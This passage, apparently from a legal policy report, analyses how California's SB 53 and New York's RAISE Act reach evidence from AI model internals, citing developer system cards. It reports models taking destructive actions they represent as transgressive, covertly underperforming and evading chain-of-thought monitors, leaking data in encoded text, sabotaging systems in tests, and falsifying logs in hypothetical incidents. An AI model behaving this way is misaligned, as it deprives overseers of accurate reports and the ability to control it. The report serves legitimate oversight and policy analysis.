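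A careful rule would also state which answers the public could see and which would go only to DIGIT. The act lets developers redact documents they publish under section 1421, which contains the framework and the transparency report, but that right would not automatically extend to a publication required by a new rule. The act also exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from the state's freedom of information law, but it does not mention other documents that DIGIT might request. That law has its own protection for trade secrets, which might cover the design of a probe.

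Large developers must already publish their frameworks, so requiring them to send DIGIT the same document would accomplish little. If the office adopted a rule requiring them to include the redacted passages, it could recover some of the access that officials would have had under the June 2025 bill, including access to redacted details of how a company uses a probe.

DIGIT might also be able to ask about model internals in the disclosure statement that large developers must file to register. Section 1428 provides that the statement "shall contain all the information required by the office", which, read broadly, would allow DIGIT to add such a question without using section 1429. However, the items listed in the section are mainly the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. These identify the company and have nothing to do with its safety methods, so a court might expect any additional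 questions to serve the same purpose. The statement is also a poor way to collect facts about individual models, because companies renew it only every two years unless ownership of the model or the reported information changes.

**Rulemaking so far.** DIGIT has begun with administrative matters. The National Law Review's compliance guide of late November 2026 reports that the registration portal is open and that the department has issued guidance requiring developers to file internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. This guidance does not change what developers must assess. The guide mentions no regulation under section 1429, on model internals or anything else.

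The Paypers reports that the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University will work with DIGIT to review developers' safety frameworks. The state launched the centre with $55 million in donations and capital, and SUNY, the State University of New York, describes its goal as foundational research into the safety, security and transparency of AI systems. Researchers with that background could tell DIGIT whether a company's account of a probe makes sense and what the office should ask next. But the act gives neither DIGIT nor the centre a right to examine the model, so they would have to rely on what the company had written.

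California has no equivalent of section 1429. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that SB 53 does not give broad rulemaking authority to the agency responsible for it. The Office of Emergency Services can recognise a federal incident-reporting rule as a substitute for the state's own, as DIGIT can in New York, but it cannot add required topics to the framework or items to the transparency report. To require developers to disclose whether they had examined activations, California's Legislature would have to amend the act.

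From January 2028, DIGIT's annual report to the governor and legislative leaders must include any updates to the act that the office recommends. Recommending a requirement on model internals might be easier than adopting one by rule, particularly if developers were likely to challenge the rule in court.

### What the standards clause requires

In both states, the first of the ten framework topics requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry consensus best practices" into its framework. Neither act names a standard, defines an industry consensus or appoints anyone to decide what qualifies. The clause is not limited to standards that existed on a particular date, so a standard published in 2028 could affect what a developer needs to describe at its next annual review.

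The acts require a company to describe how it incorporates standards, but they do not require it to adopt every relevant one. In California, a company could write that it uses an international standard to organise its risk management and consults federal guidance when it designs tests. That would describe its approach, even if it ignored half of the guidance. In New York, the company should identify the standards and explain which parts it uses. A company that incorporated no standards would find it difficult to describe in detail how it handles incorporating them, but neither act states a minimum.

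Both acts require large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a standard has more effect once a company promises in its framework to follow it. If a future standard required developers to examine activations whenever a model may be hiding a capability, a company that had committed to following the standard in full would have to examine activations in those cases. A company that had written only that the standard "informs" its work would have promised much less.

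In the RAISE Act's incident-reporting provisions, the legislature gave some outside documents legal force. DIGIT may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance on incident reporting that a developer can choose to follow in place of the state's rules. A developer that makes this choice and then fails to meet the document's requirements violates the act. The standards clause has no comparable mechanism, which is a good reason not to read it as turning voluntary standards into law.

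### Whether existing standards cover model internals

The AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), comes closest to naming interpretability. It lists "explainable and interpretable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI. A developer that incorporates the guide into its own framework therefore adopts a document that includes the term missing from the statutes.

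However, NIST uses "interpretability" differently from most AI safety researchers. For NIST, explainability concerns how a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means in the context of its intended use. Suppose a bank's model gives a loan applicant a score of 0.3. The output is interpretable in NIST's sense if the loan officer understands that this means a high chance of default, even if nobody has examined the model's activations. A deception probe has more to do with what NIST calls explainability. The guide also leaves organisations to balance the characteristics against one another according to how they use a system, so it sets no minimum for explainability or interpretability.

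NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI is more specific. It suggests documenting the results of explanation methods, such as gradient-based attribution. This method uses calculations inside the model to estimate how much each part of the input influenced the output, so it counts as an interpretability practice. But the supplement does not direct developers to use attribution before they release a model. It also lists methods that only vary the prompt and compare the answers, so a company could follow the suggestion with behavioural evidence alone.

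Newer federal guidance comes from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Its early 2026 draft guidance on automated benchmark evaluations covers how to design, run and report tests that score a model's outputs. Better benchmarks might help a developer discover what a model can do, but they do not involve its activations. If CAISI published similar guidance on validating probes, a developer would have a national document to incorporate, and readers could compare the developer's practice with it.

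ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023 for managing AI, requires an organisation to set policies, assign responsibilities, assess risks and keep improving its processes. An outside body can certify that it does so. The standard does not prescribe a technique, so a company could decide that it needs a probe or that behavioural tests are enough, and remain certified either way. Certification would still be useful evidence of how the company makes such decisions.

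The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is more technical. Its safety and security chapter commits developers of the most capable models to state-of-the-art evaluations, such as benchmarks, adversarial testing and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. A developer can do all three by observing outputs. The chapter also mentions transparency into a model's chain-of-thought reasoning as an emerging safeguard, but this reasoning is still output text.

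It is also unclear where the Code fits in the American statutes. It is not a US national standard, and no international standards body issued it. It more plausibly counts as a record of best practice, because several of the largest American developers have signed it. If researchers come to regard probes as a normal part of a good evaluation, the words "state-of-the-art" might require a developer that had incorporated the Code into its framework to use probes, even if neither the Code nor the state laws had changed.

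The Frontier Model Forum is the most obvious source of a literal industry consensus. Its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and its technical reports describe how developers assess capabilities, apply safeguards and use outside assessors. These reports can show that companies share a practice, but the Forum does not write binding standards. A report that discusses a method also does not prove that members agree to use it. The Forum may be slow to endorse any practice that some members cannot yet perform well.

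Together, these documents do not establish inspecting model internals as a consensus practice. There is broad agreement that developers should assess dangerous capabilities and document the results, and some support for explaining how a model reaches its outputs. A consensus on probes would have to be more specific, with developers agreeing on when to use one, how to test it on kinds of deception absent from its training data, and how much weight to give a clean result. Without such agreement, a company that incorporates every document discussed here can still rely entirely on behavioural tests.

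New York could eventually combine the two routes. DIGIT could issue a rule that names particular standards and requires each developer to explain whether and how it uses them. If one of those standards covered how to validate deception probes, each developer would have to say whether it used probes and, if it did, compare its methods with the standard.

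## What do developers' published frameworks and model reports say about model internals?

OpenAI's framework for SB 53 contains no commitment to study model internals, and neither do the risk assessment and mitigation rules in Google's safety framework. Anthropic, however, has reported evidence from internals in its system cards since September 2025, before SB 53 took effect, often to check how far it can trust its behavioural tests. OpenAI relies on text that its model writes in the alignment and monitoring sections of its latest system card, but reports that this text has become a less reliable guide to the model's behaviour.

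### What the frameworks promise

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 and designated it as the company's frontier AI framework under the California act (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI explains in it that the older Preparedness Framework remains the basis for how it manages the most serious risks and includes practices that go beyond the law. It is therefore harder to argue that the act obliges OpenAI to keep a promise made only in the Preparedness Framework.

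The words "interpretability" and "activations" do not appear in the newer framework. OpenAI discusses model weights and parameters only in the security section, where it explains how it encrypts them and restricts access to them.

OpenAI describes the evidence for its risk assessments broadly enough that probe results could count, but it has not promised to collect any. It draws on model evaluations, outside research, expert advice, monitoring after release and its "own internal research and signals", and it uses "the totality of available evidence" to judge whether a model has reached a threshold.

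Chain-of-thought monitoring appears in the framework only in the tiers for loss of control, OpenAI's term for people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model in the second tier can reliably evade several methods of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought. In the third, monitoring the model and its chain of thought can no longer reliably rule out that it is evading human control. These tiers describe what a model can do and don't commit OpenAI to monitoring it, but OpenAI can hardly place a model in one without testing whether it can evade such monitoring. OpenAI calls most of the loss-of-control tiers exploratory and expects they may change substantially.

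In the overview of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026), Google describes the document as a complement to its AI principles and does not mention SB 53, so the framework is better evidence of Google's practice than of what California law requires of it. Google sets a threshold for "stealth and situational awareness", which a model reaches when Google can no longer rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. Once a model reaches the threshold, Google will periodically assess the risk from misalignment. This may include assessing the model's "alignment propensities", meaning how it tends to behave when it could act against its developer's wishes. Google could study those propensities with behavioural tests, probes or both, but the framework does not specify a method.

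Google commits to adding safeguards "such as chain-of-thought monitoring on high-risk deployments" if it finds the risk from internal use unacceptable, but it names that method only as an example. Its list of possible measures against misalignment also includes auditing, which could involve a model's internals. A footnote to the list cites *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a 2025 Google DeepMind paper that treats interpretability as a way to make other safeguards more effective. Interpretability is therefore a research aim for Google, but the framework does not commit the company to using it.

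Anthropic was the first major AI company to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). Its plan covers cyberattacks, biological and nuclear threats, and loss of control. When it announced the plan, Anthropic praised the act for "preserving flexibility in how developers implement their safety measures". The plan's coverage of loss of control matters for interpretability because much of Anthropic's published work on internals concerns whether its models recognise tests, deceive people or knowingly break rules.

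### What Anthropic reports from inside its models

Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. In the system card, Anthropic wrote that its evaluations included tools from mechanistic interpretability "for the first time". Researchers in this branch of interpretability try to work out the steps of a model's computation. No transparency law was in force, so Anthropic did not begin this practice to comply with one.

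By February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was using three methods in its alignment assessment, the part of the system card about whether a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The methods were sparse autoencoders, the second networks that feature analysis relies on; attribution graphs, which show how some features influence others on the way to an answer; and activation oracles, models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations. Oracles are convenient because researchers can question them directly, but their answers are language model outputs and may be wrong. Anthropic wrote, cautiously, that it had "experimented with" the methods as practical tools.

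One of the experiments tested whether Opus 4.6 behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic used steering to inhibit the model's internal representations of being in a test, then ran its automated behavioural audits again. According to the result quoted in *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger thezvi's review of the card, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse and harmful instructions, while the effects on other evaluations were limited.

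The steering experiment led Anthropic to conclude that, in realistic conditions, Opus 4.6 might take part in harmful misuse more often than its evaluations suggested. Anthropic also offered a more reassuring explanation, that considering whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse. If so, the model would do this with real users too, and the original results would be a fair guide to its behaviour after release. On this view, the steering removed something the model needs in order to refuse, rather than revealing how it behaves when it does not suspect a test. thezvi thought Anthropic should be able to test this explanation fairly easily. He also reported that steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had less effect on awareness it did not verbalise. Anthropic may therefore have suppressed only some of the model's awareness of being tested.

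Anthropic repeated the experiment on later models. With Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, steering again made behaviour slightly worse. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic used the same three steering directions. The effect on deception and on omitting important information was slightly larger than with previous models, though Anthropic still considered it modest. Using the same directions makes the results easier to compare, but a direction that captures test awareness well in one model may capture it less well in another. Anthropic continued to rate the overall alignment risk as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

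Anthropic also used internals to monitor the training of Mythos Preview. According to *Section 4b*, a set of online notes on the card, an automated pipeline identified features for concepts such as deception, reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), evaluation awareness and distress. The pipeline periodically sampled transcripts in the later stages of training and flagged some using these features. This is monitoring rather than a pre-release test, and it can direct researchers to transcripts they would not have chosen from the text alone.

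In the June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" as it takes them. This could change how a developer responds. Clearer instructions may stop a coding agent from deleting a colleague's files again if it misunderstood its permissions, but they may not help if it represented the deletion as forbidden and went ahead. However, "aware" is an interpretation. Features associated with rule-breaking might be active because the situation resembles texts about rule-breaking, without influencing the model's decision.

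This finding did not lead to a high risk rating. The executive summary of the Mythos 5 card first described alignment risk as "low", but Anthropic (2026) corrected this to "very low" on 25 June to match the body. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reported no new concerning alignment properties. In September, Anthropic raised its assessment to "low" in the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures that models had misbehaved during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic had used evidence from internals to help interpret its tests, but it cited models' behavior as the reason for the higher rating.

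### OpenAI's findings on Astra's chain of thought

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to include incriminating information in it.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of how well one model can monitor another. In the main tests, Astra performed a task and a second model, the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. OpenAI compared monitors given only the chain of thought, only actions and outputs, or everything. It scored them by g-mean², the share of positive cases a monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that flags every case scores zero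 because it clears no negative ones.

Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol for most reasoning lengths. OpenAI found that this was mainly because Astra wrote shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence the monitor needed. The gap narrowed when Astra wrote more. Monitors that saw only actions did better with Astra, partly because Astra was less skilled at hiding what it did. In one test, Astra leaked confidential figures in conspicuous blocks of encoded text, while GPT-5.6 Sol hid them in less obvious ways, such as acrostics.

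**Controlling the reasoning.** OpenAI also told models to solve problems while following a rule about how they wrote their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. In chains of thought of roughly 750 to 1,250 tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes), Astra followed the rule 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question, it wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and still answered correctly. In a separate test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Astra followed such rules in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. A model that can control how it writes its reasoning may also be able to hide evidence from a monitor.

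OpenAI tested this possibility by instructing both models, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, which lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. It then had a monitor check the chain of thought for signs of deliberate underperformance on questions the model would otherwise have answered correctly. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of these cases for Astra, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring, which could read everything except the instruction to underperform, caught almost none for either model. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

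The results were more reassuring for other kinds of misconduct. OpenAI asked Astra to sabotage copies of its internal systems while working on a real coding task. A specialised monitor that could read everything Astra wrote and did caught almost all of the successful sabotage, although Astra sometimes kept the production system from raising its highest alarm. OpenAI also gave Astra difficult mathematics problems to solve secretly during other work. Astra solved some, but a monitor looking for irrelevant mathematics always detected it. OpenAI inferred that Astra cannot hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the danger is largely limited to misconduct that needs no written reasoning.

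The range of such misconduct may be growing. AISI tested how hard a mathematics problem each model could solve without writing any reasoning, measuring difficulty by how long the problem takes a person. Astra could solve half of the problems that take 30.9 minutes, while GPT-5.6 Sol could solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result. If the estimate is roughly right, Astra can do much more work in its activations than GPT-5.6 Sol can, without that work appearing in its chain of thought.

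### Why these findings are not evidence from internals

The monitors in these tests read prompts, written reasoning, commands and answers. None of them read Astra's activations, although OpenAI describes the chain of thought as "a window into the model's internal reasoning". AISI's test concerns computation inside the model, but even it only checks whether the answers are right. It shows that Astra solved a problem without writing out the steps, but not how Astra solved it.

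The distinction matters in the test of deliberate underperformance. Suppose Astra writes two lines of plausible reasoning and picks the wrong answer. A monitor that reads text cannot easily tell whether Astra made a mistake or answered wrongly on purpose. A probe might detect that the activations contain the right answer, or that they resemble activations from earlier cases of deliberate failure. The probe could also fail, but Astra could not remove the evidence it provides just by writing less.

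OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating and calls for auditing techniques that go beyond examining the chain of thought. It also says it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are aligned, but does not state the limit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, raised a similar concern two days before Astra's release. He wrote in a post quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) that alignment auditing was "starting to get really hard" and would need new techniques, such as ones based on interpretability.

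OpenAI released Astra anyway. It relied on other tests in which Astra respected security and safety restrictions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it extended its monitoring to all outside use in which the model can operate tools. It also noted that most of the worrying results came from tests in which it had told Astra to evade the monitors. This qualification is reasonable, because an ability to hide misconduct is harmless in a model with no tendency to misbehave. But OpenAI's evidence about that tendency is also behavioural, and Astra may have recognised some of the tests.

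### Two ways to study awareness of tests

OpenAI and Anthropic both check whether a model's awareness of being tested distorts their results, but they use different evidence. OpenAI simulated how Astra would have handled 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, then read the chains of thought for signs that the model suspected a test. It found such signs in 9.6% of Astra's runs and 2.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI removed the tasks on which either model had shown these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious misconduct flags than GPT-5.6 Sol, compared with 53% fewer on the full set. Expressed suspicion of a test therefore does not explain Astra's better record.

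However, this method can remove only the suspicions a model writes down. Since Astra often writes little and has more control over what it writes, the absence of written suspicion is weak evidence that it suspected nothing. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the highest. Given these rates and the three days it had for testing, Apollo considered the low rates of misbehaviour it observed little evidence either way about Astra's alignment.

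Anthropic's steering experiments can in principle affect awareness that a model never expresses. They also provide causal evidence because they measure how behaviour changes when the representation is weakened, whereas OpenAI compares runs that may differ in other ways. However, steering is less selective and may weaken other abilities along with awareness. OpenAI's method does not alter the model, and anyone with the transcripts could repeat it. The two methods would be most informative on the same model, where a developer could test whether suppressing awareness through steering changes behaviour in runs that contain no written suspicion.

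### The probes in Astra's biology tests

The word "probes" in the Astra card shows how difficult it can be to tell whether a developer has used model internals at all. In the section on biological and chemical risks, OpenAI explains that Astra often refuses dangerous questions, which can make it look less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore uses "probes" to identify refusals and counts the refusals as correct answers.

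OpenAI does not say in that passage what kind of probe it means. The word could refer to classifiers trained on activations, which would make this an interpretability practice, or to a program that reads the answers, which would make it a behavioural one.

The adjustment raised Astra's score from below the benchmark to above it on one test. On this 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33%, below the 80% benchmark that OpenAI takes from experts' consensus answers. Counting refusals and partial answers as correct added 16 questions and raised the score to 90%. On two other tests, the adjustment changed the scores, but neither crossed its benchmark. OpenAI reported that Astra scored above the benchmark on three of its four tests and, as a precaution, treated it as highly capable in this area.

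This kind of probe can mistake an ordinary wrong answer for a refusal, which is a fairly safe error because it makes Astra look more dangerous than it is. It can also miss a refusal, which makes Astra look less dangerous than it is. A reader would need both error rates to judge the adjusted score, and SB 53 probably does not require OpenAI to publish them.

### Which disclosures the law called for

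Under its framework, OpenAI records the results of its risk assessments in a Safety and Security Model Report, which it identifies as the transparency report under SB 53, and "also" publishes details in system cards. The Astra card may therefore contain details that OpenAI does not treat as legal disclosures. The table applies SB 53 to the subject of each disclosure, whichever document contains it.

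| Disclosure | Does it use internals? | Status under SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's steering against awareness of tests | Yes | Covered if used, where Anthropic relies on the result to assess loss of control |
| Anthropic's finding that Mythos 5 represents some of its actions as transgressive | Yes | Covered if used, on the same condition |
| Anthropic's feature-based monitoring of training | Yes | Voluntary, unless its framework names the practice or a risk assessment relies on it |
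| OpenAI's tests of Astra's chain of thought | No | Covered if used, because OpenAI relies on monitoring as a safeguard |
| OpenAI's probes for refusals | Unclear | Covered if used, because they affected a capability assessment |
| OpenAI's research on activation monitoring | Yes | Voluntary |

Anthropic could argue that its interpretability experiments fall outside SB 53. It describes its tests for dangerous capabilities as "mandated" by its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own risk policy, in the summary of the Opus 4.6 card. It mentions the interpretability experiments separately, as part of the alignment assessment, and does not call them mandated. If the alignment assessment is not "conducted pursuant to" Anthropic's framework for SB 53, the duty to summarise does not apply to it.

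The duty to summarise probably applies to Anthropic's alignment assessment as a whole, for two reasons. Anthropic's plan for SB 53 includes loss of control, which an alignment assessment directly concerns. And in September 2026, Anthropic expressed its conclusion on alignment as a level of "risk of catastrophic harm", so it can hardly maintain that the work behind that conclusion has nothing to do with catastrophic risk. But a short summary could fairly omit the steering experiments, since Anthropic described their effects as modest.

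The most important legal question about Astra is which loss-of-control tier OpenAI assigned it. The company defines its second tier partly by a model's ability to evade chain-of-thought monitoring, which Astra did when instructed. But a model in that tier must also reliably evade several other methods, and monitors with full access caught most of Astra's sabotage, so a reasonable assessor could decide either way. The safety overview puts Astra at the critical level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework but gives no loss-of-control tier. If OpenAI assessed Astra against these tiers, SB 53 requires its transparency report to summarise the result. The act does not require developers to publish the error rates of individual monitors, so OpenAI went well beyond it by publishing figures as unfavourable as the 11% detection rate.

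From January 2027, New York's "in detail" wording may require more changes to OpenAI's framework than to its model reports, because the framework's phrase "the totality of available evidence" is not a detailed description. If OpenAI's refusal probes read activations, they would be good candidates for inclusion in the framework, because they help determine whether a model scores above a benchmark.

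### Research published outside these documents

Developers also publish interpretability research that has no direct connection to a release. In December 2025, Google DeepMind released what Axios calls the largest open set of interpretability tools so far. DeepMind hopes to use them to find "discrepancies between a model's communicated reasoning and its internal state". OpenAI's monitors could not obtain this kind of evidence from Astra's text.

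The tools, called Gemma Scope 2, are for Google's Gemma 3 models, whose weights anyone can download. Google trained the largest, which has 27 billion parameters, on about 14 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, training took about 2.3 × 10^24 operations, or roughly 2% of the threshold for a frontier model. Google could have kept the tools private without consequence under either state's law. Releasing them creates no duty to report whether Google uses similar tools on Gemini, its flagship model family.

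Interpretability methods can move from research into safety assessments. In 2024, Anthropic's researchers used sparse autoencoders to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and in 2026 they published work on how a model represents emotions. Neither project was part of a decision to release a model, so both papers were voluntary disclosures. Anthropic then used methods from both projects in its system card for Mythos Preview to study what happens inside the model when it misbehaves.

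## Do incident and internal-use reports reach what happens inside a model?

Neither state requires a developer that reports a critical safety incident to explain what happened inside the model. Evidence from the model's internals can still help show that an incident took place, especially one in which the model deceived its developer. But a probe score without any outward act is unlikely to be enough. The internal-use summaries could contain more of this evidence, but they are confidential, so the public would not learn of it.

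### The four kinds of incident

California and New York define a critical safety incident in the same words. Three of the four kinds of incident require actual harm, as Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

| Kind of incident | What must have happened | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of model weights | Someone accesses, changes or copies out a frontier model's weights without authorisation | Death or bodily injury |
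| Realised catastrophic risk | A catastrophic risk materialises | On the natural reading, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage |
| Loss of control | The developer loses control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury |
| Deception of the developer | A model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk |

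A breach of weights or a loss of control is a critical safety incident if it injures one person, but financial loss alone is not enough, even if a thief copies weights worth several billion dollars. Property damage counts only towards a realised catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's text also excludes any fall in the value of equity, so a drop in a company's share price after an attack would not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

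A model's internals could help explain what caused a death or injury, though the developer seldom needs a probe to learn that something went wrong. Suppose a model that controls a chemical plant keeps a valve open after its operator orders a shutdown, and a worker suffers burns. Researchers might study the model's activations to find out whether it represented the order and disregarded it, or never treated it as an order. The answer could affect whether the incident counts as a loss of control or merely a malfunction, and neither law defines "loss of control".

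### When a model deceives its developer

Evidence from a model's internals could matter most for incidents in which the model deceives its developer, because this kind of incident requires no injury. The model must use "deceptive techniques" against the developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A coding agent that falsifies the record of its actions so that a monitor will overlook them might meet this definition, but a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund does not.

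Neither law explains what makes a technique deceptive. Arnold and Llerena note that deception is hard to define, particularly if it depends on an AI agent's intentions. An agent that finds a way around a restriction may have deceived a developer that expected it to comply, or it may have used every available means to finish its task.

The definition excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. For example, when OpenAI told Astra to hide deliberate underperformance from a monitor, any deception was the purpose of the test. The exclusion also covers researchers who instruct a model to lie so that they can train a probe. But if a model alters its activity log during a mathematics test, the developer cannot rely on the exclusion merely because a test was under way. The exclusion also does not apply to the other three kinds of incident, so an injury caused by a model that escapes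 control during a test could still be reportable.

Broad alignment audits are harder to classify. A developer might run thousands of simulated tasks to see whether a model misbehaves in any way, and find that it has tampered with the real monitoring system rather than the simulated one. The company could argue that it designed the audit to elicit misconduct of every sort. The state could reply that the audit was designed to elicit deception inside the simulation, not attacks on the company's actual controls. The state's argument is better, because the exclusion is meant to avoid penalising developers for testing their models, and a model that defeats its real monitoring has gone beyond what they were testing for.

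Finally, the model must deceive the developer "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Neither law specifies the baseline for this increase, which could be the developer's last assessment of the same model or the risk from its predecessor. A model that fakes the result of a minor software test has deceived its developer and defeated a control, but that would be hard to connect to 50 deaths. The connection is much stronger if the model disables the monitoring the developer relies on to stop cyberattacks.

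### Whether a probe score is enough

Suppose a company runs its deception probe on a coding agent, and the score crosses the cut-off while the agent reports that it has finished a task. An investigation could then have several outcomes.

If the company finds that the agent deleted entries from its activity log, the deletion is the deceptive act. The company may have used the probe to find the deletion, but it would have an incident to consider even without the probe as evidence. The probe matters more if the agent claimed to have run a security scan that it never ran. The transcript shows that the claim was false, but the agent might have confused one scan with another. If the agent's activations indicate that it represented the scan as not done, the company has evidence of deception rather than error.

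The investigation might instead find nothing false, missing or altered. The company would then know something about the model's activations, but could not identify a deceptive technique the model had used. The definition covers conduct, since it applies to a model that "uses" deceptive techniques to subvert controls. A disposition to deceive that has not yet affected any output would matter to the company's risk assessment, but it is not a critical safety incident.

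Deliberate underperformance is the best candidate for an incident that only a model's internals could reveal. If a model gives plausible wrong answers in a test of dangerous knowledge, those answers are outward behaviour, but nobody reading the transcript would recognise them as misconduct. The exclusion for evaluations might not apply, because the developer designed the test to measure knowledge, not to provoke deception. If the developer uses the test score to choose safeguards, a false score could materially increase catastrophic risk. A developer could dispute whether a capability test is one of its "controls or monitoring", but the term fits reasonably well if the result determines which safeguards the model gets.

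Even in that case, a single score would be weak evidence, because false alarms could outnumber correct flags. If one statement in 1,000 is a lie, a probe that detects 90% of lies and wrongly flags 2% of honest statements would flag 90 of the 100 lies in a set of 100,000 statements, along with 1,998 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only about 4% of its flags would be correct. If a second probe with the same error rates flagged the same statement, and the two probes' errors were independent, the probability of a lie would rise to about 67%. The true figure would be lower, because probes trained on the same scripted lies tend to miss the same lies and wrongly flag the same honest statements. A developer would need some other evidence, such as a steering experiment in which the model's answers improved once researchers suppressed the relevant direction.

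Neither law requires developers to search for incidents in this way. A company must run a probe if its framework lists one as a way of identifying incidents, but a company whose framework lists only staff review of transcripts has no duty to look further.

### When the deadline starts

California requires a developer to report an incident within 15 days of "discovering" it. New York allows 72 hours from when the developer either determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts sufficient to establish a "reasonable belief" that one has.

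The difference in wording may matter more than the difference in deadlines. Suppose the company's probe flags an agent on Monday. On Wednesday an engineer finds that the agent altered its log to hide access to a restricted system, and three weeks later a committee concludes that this was a critical safety incident. In New York, the 72 hours probably begin on Wednesday, because the altered log and the probe score together support a reasonable belief that an incident occurred. In California, the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when the committee reached its conclusion. A court construing SB 53 liberally might reject that argument, since a company could otherwise delay its report by delaying its decision, but the text does not rule the argument out.

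At the error rates above, Monday's score alone would not start the reporting period in either state, though it can contribute to a reasonable belief alongside other evidence.

New York's test depends only on what the developer has learned, even if it should have learned more. A developer that studies its models' internals will therefore have to decide whether to report possible incidents that a developer that never examines activations would miss. Evidence from internals will seldom determine whether either state's 24-hour deadline applies, because a company that sees an imminent risk of death or serious injury will usually have evidence from the model's behavior.

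### What an incident report contains

Both laws direct a state office to set up a reporting mechanism with the same four items:

- the date of the incident;
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident;
- a short and plain statement describing it;
- whether it was associated with internal use of a frontier model.

None of these requires a developer to explain the model's behavior by what happened inside it. A developer can simply describe what the model did, even if its researchers have worked out why. The requirement to give the reasons an incident qualifies for reporting comes closest to requiring internal evidence. If a company reports that a model deliberately failed a capability test, it has to say why it thinks so. If the only good reason is a pattern in the model's activations, a candid report would mention it, but could do so in one sentence, without error rates or a description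 of the method.

Researchers often need weeks to find an explanation inside the model, so it may come after the developer has filed the report. Under both laws, a developer that learns more "may" file an amended report, so adding the explanation is voluntary unless New York's DIGIT adopts a rule requiring it.

Arnold and Llerena think the required contents are too limited to answer the important questions after an incident. They list many such questions about the Hugging Face attack, including whether strong pressures in the task caused the models' behaviour or it emerged more naturally. Researchers could investigate this causal question by changing the prompts, examining activations, or preferably both. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues also write that California's remaining work includes getting sufficient information about serious incidents to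 government.

The public learns even less than the state. *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, a web page from California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), directs developers and the public to a portal for filing confidential reports. Nobody can obtain these reports through a public records request. The office may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, though CalMatters (2025) notes that even legislators may receive versions with alleged trade secrets removed. Those deletions could easily include the details of a probe. From January 2027, the office must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, which is unlikely to reveal how a particular model came to deceive its developer.

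### Internal-use summaries

Large developers must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, whether or not anything has gone wrong. California lets a developer replace the default three-month schedule with another reasonable one, while New York requires DIGIT to agree to the change.

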